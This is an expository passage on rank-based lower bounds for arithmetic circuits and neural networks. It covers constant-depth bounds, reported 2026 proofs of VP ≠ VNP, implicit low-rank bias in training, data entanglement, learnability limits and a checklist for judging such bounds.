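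Another approach is to map a high-order tensor to one of lower order, such as 3, and use a lower bound on that tensor's CP rank in place of matrix rank. *More barriers for rank methods, via a "numeric to symbolic" transfer* (2019) proves that, for any fixed lower order, even the best possible bounds for the lower-order tensors improve on the trivial bound by at most a constant factor.

### Bounds for circuits of constant depth

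These barriers limit what rank can prove about sums of single products, but rank can still give strong results for circuits with several levels of multiplication. Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas proved in 2021 that constant-depth arithmetic circuits need super-polynomial size to compute one entry of the product of d matrices of size n×n, even with no restriction on how their gates are connected. A deeper circuit can compute this entry in polynomial size by multiplying the matrices in pairs, which takes about log₂ d levels of matrix multiplication.

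The proof first converts the circuit so that every product multiplies polynomials in different groups of variables, and every term of a polynomial contains one variable from each of that polynomial's groups. The conversion can increase the size by a power of d^d. This increase is polynomial in n if d is at most about log n/log log n, which is the range the theorem covers.

The proof then measures relative rank, the rank of a matrix divided by the square root of its number of entries. A square matrix of full rank has relative rank 1, and every non-square matrix has relative rank below 1. Relative ranks multiply under the Kronecker product, as ordinary ranks do. The key step is to make the groups of variables unequal in size.

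Suppose two groups of eight variables index the rows and three groups of four index the columns. The full matrix is then 64×64. A product of two polynomials might use one row group and one column group in its first factor, and the remaining groups in its second. The factors have matrices of size 8×4 and 8×16, with ranks of at most 4 and 8, so the product has rank at most 32. No other way of dividing the groups between the factors allows a higher rank, because no smaller selection of these groups gives a square matrix. If all the groups had the same size, both factors could be square and the product could have full rank.

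In this example, each factor divides the relative rank by at least √2, so a product of t factors has relative rank at most 2^(−t/2). A sum of s such products has relative rank at most s·2^(−t/2). If the whole polynomial has relative rank close to 1, s must therefore be at least roughly 2^(t/2). Products with few factors require applying the same reasoning to the levels below them.

For Δ levels of multiplication, the resulting lower bound on size is n raised to a power of order d^(1/4^Δ). *Raise the constant-depth arithmetic exponent*, an entry in an online list of open problems, describes later improvements. In 2022, Bhargav, Dutta and Saxena replaced 4^Δ with about 2.618^Δ. They also constructed a circuit of almost matching size on which the measure reaches its maximum, so this measure cannot give a much better bound. In 2024, Forbes extended the result to every field.

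The exponent of n grows slowly. With Δ = 2 and d = 1,000, it is about 1.5 in the original bound and 2.7 in the improved one, ignoring constant factors. Any polynomial with a small circuit of unlimited depth also has a circuit with two levels of multiplication whose size is n to a power of order √d, an exponent of about 32 for d = 1,000. A lower bound larger than this for circuits with two levels of multiplication would therefore have ruled out small circuits of any depth, which made it a promising route to proving VP ≠ VNP.

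### The proofs of November 2026

VP is the class of polynomial families that have polynomial degree, polynomially many variables and arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. VNP also includes families defined as sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. Its standard example is the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. For the 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc.

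In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP and VNP are different. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n×n matrix needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω allows for a constant factor in the exponent. This bound grows faster than any power of n, but only slightly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the bound would be n² for n = 256 and n³ for n of about 134 million.

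The bound applies to all networks built from additions and multiplications, whatever their depth and connections. It does not separate deep networks from shallow ones, because even deep networks need super-polynomial size. Formulas are a special kind of circuit, so the result also gives the super-polynomial bound on formulas that Raz had hoped to get from tensors, but it does not provide an explicit tensor with CP rank close to the maximum.

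Anthropic's proof goes beyond rank methods. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that the proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to divide the problem into two cases. It uses a rank argument for one case and diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every member of a list, for the other.

We can multiply k copies of a tensor by combining their first modes into a single mode, their second modes into another, and so on, so that the order stays the same. The asymptotic rank is the limit of the k-th root of this product's CP rank as k grows. The points of the asymptotic spectrum are functions that assign a number to each tensor, are multiplicative under this product, and meet a few other conditions. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) explains that matricization ranks are among these points,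 and that a tensor's asymptotic rank is the largest value that any point assigns to it. To prove a bound above the matricization ranks, we therefore need other points of the spectrum. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reformulates the techniques of the November proofs as ways to construct such points and derive lower bounds from them.

Matrix multiplication gives an example of a bound that no rank method could have proved. Consider a network with three patches, each an n×n matrix, whose representation functions are the M = n² matrix entries. Its output is the trace of X₁X₂X₃, the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. Every matricization of the coefficient tensor has rank M, but the tensor's CP rank is at least n^ω. Here ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, meaning that the best possible algorithm multiplies two n×n matrices in about n^ω steps.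 Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts how OpenAI proved in October that ω is at most 9/4, and in November that it cannot be lower.

A shallow circuit therefore needs at least n^(9/4) = M^(9/8) channels to compute this function. For n above 4,096, this exceeds 8M, the largest lower bound that rank methods can prove at order 3. For n = 65,536, the circuit needs at least 69 billion channels. Rank methods could prove a lower bound of at most 34 billion, and matricization at most 4.3 billion.

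## Judging what a rank bound says about trained networks

A rank bound concerns all the functions a network design can compute. Training selects one of them, depending on the data and the optimization method. Even a very large bound may therefore have little bearing on the networks that people train.

### Whether training leads to typical weights

Many of the bounds hold for almost all weights, so they hold for randomly initialized weights. But gradient descent then changes the weights and may move them towards the exceptions.

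*Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2022) reports a tendency of this kind in the deep product-pooling circuit. The paper studies the hierarchical tensor rank, which is the list of ranks on the cuts that each separate one group in the pooling tree from all other inputs. For eight inputs pooled in pairs, the list covers the single inputs, the pairs and the two halves.

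Their analysis follows each channel at each pooling step. If pooling multiplies two locations, three weight vectors belong to a channel. Two of them give the weighted sums that pooling multiplies, and the third contains the weights that the next layer gives to the product. Let σ be the product of the three vectors' lengths. The analysis assumes infinitely small training steps and initial weights close to zero:

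1. The differences between the squared lengths of the three vectors never change. They are tiny at the start, so they stay tiny.
2. If the lengths are exactly equal, σ grows at the rate 3c·σ^(4/3), where c measures how fast the loss would fall if the channel's contribution grew.
3. A large channel therefore grows much faster than a small one with the same c.

If c is constant, σ^(−1/3) falls at the constant rate c. Suppose two channels have the same c, and their vectors start with lengths of 0.1 and 0.05. Their values of σ then start at 0.001 and 0.000125, a ratio of 8. When the larger σ reaches 1, the smaller is 0.00075, a ratio of 1,331. If all the initial weights are ten times smaller, the ratio at that point is about a million.

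Training thus tends to add channels one after another, and it can fit the data before most of them have grown. Razin and colleagues prove that a network with only a few sizable channels at each pooling step is close to a tensor of low hierarchical rank. They do not prove that training always minimises this rank, which would require showing that the larger channels keep a value of c at least as high as the smaller ones throughout training. In an experiment with a tensor of order 4 and rank 5 on every cut of the tree, gradient descent recovered the whole tensor from some of its entries with an error of 0.005.

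The tendency toward low rank does not undermine the bound for the shallow circuit, because that bound uses the odd–even cut, where rank can be high even when it is low on every cut of the tree. For example, the function (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄)(1 + x₅x₆)(1 + x₇x₈) has rank 2 on the cuts around single inputs and rank 1 on the tree's other cuts, but rank 16 on the odd–even cut. The tendency matters more for theorems about wide late layers or interactions between distant regions, because a trained network may use only a small part of the rank its design allows. The unused channels are small but not zero, so the exact rank can still be maximal while most singular values are negligible.

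*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* reports that later studies found a similar preference for low rank in other types of networks. It also shows that the preference for low rank is not just a preference for small norms. In some problems where a product of matrices has to match a few known entries, gradient descent drives every norm of the product towards infinity while its rank approaches the minimum.

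### Changing the training instead of the network

Convolutional networks often fail on tasks that depend on distant parts of an image. The usual explanation is that they cannot express the required functions. If training also favours functions with low rank between distant regions, changing the training objective might help without changing the architecture.

Razin and colleagues tested this with a penalty based on separation rank. If a function has rank 1 between regions I and J, it is a product g(I)·g′(J), so changing the pixels in J rescales the gradient with respect to the pixels in I but leaves it on the same line. But for x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, the gradient with respect to x₁ and x₂ is (x₃, x₄), which can point in any direction. At each training step, the method chooses two separate regions I and J at random and replaces the pixels in J with those of another image. It then adds a penalty that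 is largest when the gradients for I before and after the replacement lie on the same line.

They trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on two tasks. In one, the network had to decide whether two small photographs on a black background belonged to the same class. In the other, called Pathfinder, it had to decide whether a dashed curve connected two circles. As the photographs moved farther apart or the curve grew longer, the accuracy of the network trained without the penalty fell, often to around 50%, no better than guessing. The penalty improved accuracy substantially, including for a deeper network, ResNet34, and for networks that already used standard methods against overfitting.

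The same architecture succeeded with one training objective and failed with another, so a lack of expressive power cannot fully explain the failure. The experiment does not show that low rank caused the failure, because the penalty acts on gradient directions and may help in other ways.

### Whether the data requires high rank

A network needs high rank only if its task requires it. *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (Alexander, De La Vega et al., 2023) turns this into a condition on the data for a deep product-pooling circuit in the general HT form, with at most R channels at each location.

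Each example consists of N vectors x₁, …, x_N and a label y, which is 1 or −1. The loss is max(0, 1 − y·h), where h is the network's output. If all the vectors have length at most 1 and the network's tensor W has norm at most 1, then h lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is simply 1 − y·h. Averaging over the data gives

average loss = 1 − ⟨D, W⟩,

where D is the average of y · x₁ ⊗ … ⊗ x_N, and ⟨D, W⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The data therefore affects the loss only through the tensor D. The best network is the one whose tensor points most nearly in the direction of D.

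Alexander and colleagues measure the entanglement entropy of D on the cuts of the pooling tree. Let ε be the distance between D and the best network's tensor after scaling both to norm 1. They prove two results:

- If the entropy on some cut exceeds ln R + 2ε·ln K + 2√(2ε), where K is the highest possible rank on that cut, no network of this kind comes within ε of D, for ε up to ¼.
- If the entropy on every cut is at most ε²·ln R/(8N − 12), some network comes within ε of D.

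Alexander and colleagues describe their low-entropy condition as necessary and sufficient, but the two thresholds are far apart. With N = 16, vectors of length 10, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the necessary threshold for the cut into halves is 6.9 and the sufficient one is 0.0002. The highest possible entropy on this cut is 18.4, and a random tensor has an average of at least 17.2. The results therefore rule out random data but do not settle the case of data with an entropy of 1 or 5. The paper notes that an entropy of around ln R can be low enough if the singular values after the R-th are small.

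The results also concern a particular loss rather than the error rate. A network that outputs 0.01 times the correct label classifies every example correctly but has a loss of 0.99.

### Rearranging the inputs

If low entanglement matters, changing the order of the inputs should affect accuracy. Alexander and colleagues swapped random pairs of samples in recordings of spoken words, making the same swaps in every recording. As they made more swaps, average entanglement rose and accuracy fell for a convolutional network, a recurrent network called S4, and a transformer with attention limited to nearby inputs.

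They then tried to undo a complete shuffle. Searching for the order with the lowest entanglement is too slow, so their algorithm uses correlations between inputs. It splits the inputs into two equal groups with as little total correlation between the groups as possible, then splits each group the same way until only single inputs remain. The table gives test accuracies for recordings with 2,048 samples. IGTD is an earlier method for arranging inputs.

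| Network | Original order | Shuffled | Rearranged by the algorithm | Rearranged by IGTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 59.8% | 5.5% | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| S4 | 69.6% | 9.4% | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| Local attention | 48.1% | 7.8% | 12.9% | 7.0% |

The algorithm also helped on three tabular datasets whose columns had no natural order. On one of them, semeion, it raised the local-attention network's accuracy from 60.9% to 78.0%. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, reached 91%.

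These results are good evidence that input order matters to networks that combine neighbouring inputs first, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The algorithm ignores the labels, which are part of D, and shuffling also destroys other regularities. For example, a spoken word remains the same word if it starts slightly later, but a convolutional network can exploit this only if the samples are in order. Alexander and colleagues suggest that such effects explain why the algorithm recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

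Low entanglement on the tree's cuts means that a deep network fits the data well. For depth to be necessary, D must also have many sizable singular values on another cut, such as the odd–even one, which these experiments did not measure. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* offers some evidence against the need for depth, since functions of extremely low rank can fit standard image-recognition datasets. Text may be different. Alexander and colleagues point out that the best networks for text usually connect distant inputs, but they leave open which cuts have low entanglement for text.

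### Functions that training cannot find

Even if a task requires a function that only deep networks can compute at reasonable size, training may fail to find it. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies this with fractals. One example uses the Cantor set, which we construct by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n steps, 2^n pieces are left. The network has to decide whether a given point in the original interval lies in one of these pieces or in a gap.

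A ReLU network of depth 2n + 1 and width 10 can solve this task by folding the pieces on top of each other, one level at a time. A network with one hidden layer must have a separate linear section for every piece, so for n = 50 it needs more than 10^15 units.

Whether a deep network can learn the task depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. Suppose they all come from the smallest gaps:

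1. The pieces that remain after most of the steps have a tiny total length. In a randomly initialized network, the bends created by the ReLU units are therefore likely to miss all of them.
2. The network is then linear on each of these pieces.
3. Within each piece, the positive and negative examples have the same average position. A linear function has the same average on both, so their contributions to the gradient cancel.

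For n = 50 and a network of depth 101 and width 100, the theorem implies that, with probability at least 99%, the gradient is exactly zero at the start of training and the error is 50%. The network has more than enough units to represent the answer, but gradient descent cannot change the weights when the gradient is zero.

At this depth, the smallest gaps are about 10^(−24) wide, far below the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic near 1. Experiments with a two-dimensional fractal of only five levels showed a milder version of the effect. When negative examples came equally from all levels, deeper networks did better, and a wide network of depth 5 made almost no errors. But accuracy fell sharply as more of the negative examples came from the smallest gaps. For another of the fractals, the Sierpinski triangle, this shift made no difference once the network was wide enough.

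Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured more generally that if the accuracy of shallow networks on a task is exponentially close to that of guessing, gradient-based training of deep networks will also fail.

### How far the conjecture holds

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved part of the conjecture. Under certain conditions, gradient descent on a deep network makes almost no progress if no three-layer network noticeably outperforms a constant output of 0. The result covers Matus Telgarsky's example of depth separation, a function that alternates between 1 and −1 on 2^n narrow stripes.

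The theorem has substantial conditions. Its proof assumes exact gradients averaged over all possible inputs, and smooth activations instead of ReLU. It also treats the number of input variables as fixed, because the width of the theorem's three-layer networks grows exponentially with that number.

A second theorem covers statistical-query algorithms, which learn from approximate averages over the data rather than from individual examples. Such an algorithm can efficiently learn to do slightly better than guessing on a class of functions exactly when weighted sums of polynomially many fixed features can do so.

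One of the resulting examples is also a standard case for matricization. Its inputs are n pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ), with each entry 1 or −1. The function is a product of n factors, one for each pair, and a factor is −1 if both inputs in its pair are −1 and 1 otherwise. Each factor equals (1 + xᵢ + zᵢ − xᵢzᵢ)/2, so a deep circuit that first pools these pairs needs only two channels in its first layer. With the x's as rows and the z's as columns, the function's matrix is a Kronecker product of n copies of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its rank is 2^n, and all its singular values are equal. For n = 20, a shallow circuit needs 1,048,576 channels to compute this function exactly, and one with 1,000 channels accounts for less than 0.1% of its squared norm.

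This is the strongest kind of approximation bound the method can give. But Malach and colleagues prove that if only some of the pairs matter and the learner doesn't know which, no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn these functions. The equal singular values that make the bound strong also mean that a smaller model can barely begin to approximate them.

A function can be hard to learn even if its rank is low. A parity function, which is the product of an unknown subset of the inputs, has a coefficient tensor of CP rank 1, so a shallow circuit needs only one channel to compute it. Yet Malach and colleagues show that efficient statistical-query algorithms cannot learn parity functions.

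Several results limit what we can conclude from these failures. In both cases, solving linear equations reveals the unknown subset if individual examples without errors are available. Malach and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, though the proof relies on a specially constructed network. Their theorems do not cover some other known separations between two-layer and three-layer networks, because two-layer networks seem able to approximate the functions involved to some extent. They left open whether deeper networks can learn those functions to high accuracy.

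*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) shows that gradient descent can successfully train a network one layer at a time when intermediate results of the computation are correlated with the final output. Depth is therefore most likely to help on tasks where a shallow network does fairly well and a deep one does better. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz observe that real tasks often follow this pattern. A theorem that only rules out exact computation by shallow networks is compatible with this pattern, but one that rules out even slight success by them may describe functions that ordinary training cannot learn.

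### The conjecture about product pooling

In 2016, Cohen and Shashua conjectured that product-pooling networks, for which depth helps at almost all weights, might outperform ReLU networks once better training methods existed. This did not happen in the following years. In 2023, Alexander and colleagues, including Cohen, still described these networks as less common than ReLU networks, although they cited several studies in which product-based networks were competitive, including one that classified particle physics data. Researchers in this area came to use product-pooling circuits mainly for analysis, proving results about them and then testing the resulting ideas on ordinary networks.

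The conjecture depends on training methods that may not yet exist, so the limited use of product pooling does not refute it. But the argument for it is weak because it relies on the share of weight settings for which depth helps, which would matter if we chose weights at random. Training can find a useful function that occupies a small part of the weight space or miss one that occupies a large part.

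For ordinary networks, experiments supported the qualitative predictions about pooling windows and layer widths, but the predicted depth threshold for self-attention was far from the measured values.

### Models that really do multiply

For some models, a product network is the model itself rather than a simplified substitute. Sharir, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Tensorial Mixture Models*, use the convolutional arithmetic circuit as a probability distribution over images. Each patch comes from one of M simple distributions, such as Gaussians. If dᵢ is the number of the distribution for patch i, the probability density of an image is

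P(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ A(d₁, …, d_N) · P(x₁ | d₁) ⋯ P(x_N | d_N),

where the sum runs over all combinations of indices. The coefficient tensor A now contains the probabilities of these combinations, so its entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. The circuit ensures this if the weights of every weighted sum are nonnegative and add up to 1.

Both decompositions then have a statistical meaning. In the shallow circuit, a single hidden variable selects a channel, and all patches are independent given its value. The deep circuit is a tree of hidden variables, each of which determines the probabilities for the variables below it.

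Sharir and colleagues prove that depth keeps its advantage when the weights must be nonnegative. The explicit weights for the original lower bound need only a small change. Suppose that M = 2 and the two indices in each pair of neighbouring patches are always equal, with probability ½ for each value. The matrix of one pair is then half the 2×2 identity. For 20 patches, the full matrix is the 1,024 × 1,024 identity divided by 1,024, so the shallow model needs 1,024 channels. The argument with minors extends the bound to almost all permitted weights.

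The product structure also makes it easy to handle missing patches. If a patch is missing, we have to sum the probabilities of everything it could contain. Each P(xᵢ | dᵢ) adds up to 1 over all possible patches, so we can set the M representation values for that patch to 1 and run the circuit as usual. Most image classifiers have to fill in the missing pixels first. Sharir and colleagues trained the model by gradient descent to predict an image's class and to give high probability to the images themselves. They report the best results at the time for classifying images with missing data.

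### What subtraction adds

Circuits that allow subtraction can be much smaller than those with only nonnegative weights. Let a and b be whole numbers from 1 to n. The function

(a − b)² = a²·1 − 2·a·b + 1·b²

is a sum of three products, one of them with a minus sign. Without negative numbers, it needs more:

1. For each number a, let S(a) be the set of products whose first factor is positive at a.
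2. If a and b differ, the function is positive at (a, b), so some product is positive there. This product belongs to S(a).
3. It cannot belong to S(b), because it would then be positive at (b, b), where the function is 0. So none of the sets S(1), …, S(n) contains another.
4. With k products, there are at most C(k, ⌊k/2⌋) sets with this property, by Sperner's theorem.

For n = 1,048,576, this requires at least 23 products instead of 3, and the number grows without limit as n increases. Matrix rank alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because it is 3 in both.

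A probability model must not produce negative values, but it can use subtraction if it squares its output at the end. For example, a circuit can compute a − b with two products and then square the result. If the matrix before squaring has rank R, squaring each entry gives a matrix of rank at most R(R + 1)/2, so R must be at least roughly the square root of the output's rank. For a 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix, this general bound requires R to be at least 45. R must in fact be 1,024, because the only matrices whose entrywise squares give the identity are diagonal, with diagonal entries of 1 or −1. Squaring therefore gives no advantage for some distributions, though it greatly reduces the circuit size needed for others.

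### Tensor networks and bilinear layers

Chen and colleagues describe the tensor networks used in machine learning as explicit multilinear models, meaning the output is linear in each input vector separately. Rank bounds apply directly to such models, as they do to CP-MLP blocks.

Rank also limits what a bilinear layer can compute. Each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same inputs, so the output of a layer with m units is a weighted sum of m terms of the form (u·x)(v·x). The coefficients of this output form a symmetric matrix, to which each unit contributes a matrix of rank at most 2. A function whose symmetric matrix has rank R therefore needs at least R/2 units. For example, the matrix for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has rank 4, so the function needs at least two units, and two are enough. If the layer is part of a larger network with softmax or normalization, the bound applies to the layer but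 not to the whole network.

Tensor decompositions have another use in ordinary networks that is easy to confuse with this one. As Borsoi and colleagues describe, engineers store a network's weights in a low-rank format to save memory, and LoRA, a common method for adapting language models, similarly restricts changes to the weights to low rank. But low-rank weights do not imply that the network's function has low rank. For example, a single ReLU unit has only one weight vector, but its function can have exponentially high rank.

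### A checklist for reading a rank bound

- Check what a single unit of the comparison network can depend on. If each unit sees only one patch, a few ordinary units that see all the inputs may compute the same function.
- Insert the sizes of a real network into the formula, including the constants. An exponential bound can be trivial for four inputs, and the separating function may need more numerical precision than a computer has.
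- Find out whether "almost all" refers to separate or shared weights. Neither kind of result covers trained weights.
- Look for a bound on the approximation error, preferably in the loss that matters for the task.
- Ask whether anyone has measured the singular values of trained networks or real data on the cut that the proof uses.
- Ask whether a simple model does better than guessing on the separating function. If not, gradient descent may be unable to learn it.
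- In experiments, check what else changed along with the rank, such as the number of weights, the amount of computation or the ease of training.
- Compare the operations in the theorem with those in the network. If the proof replaces softmax, ReLU or max pooling with products, treat its consequences for the original network as hypotheses to test.
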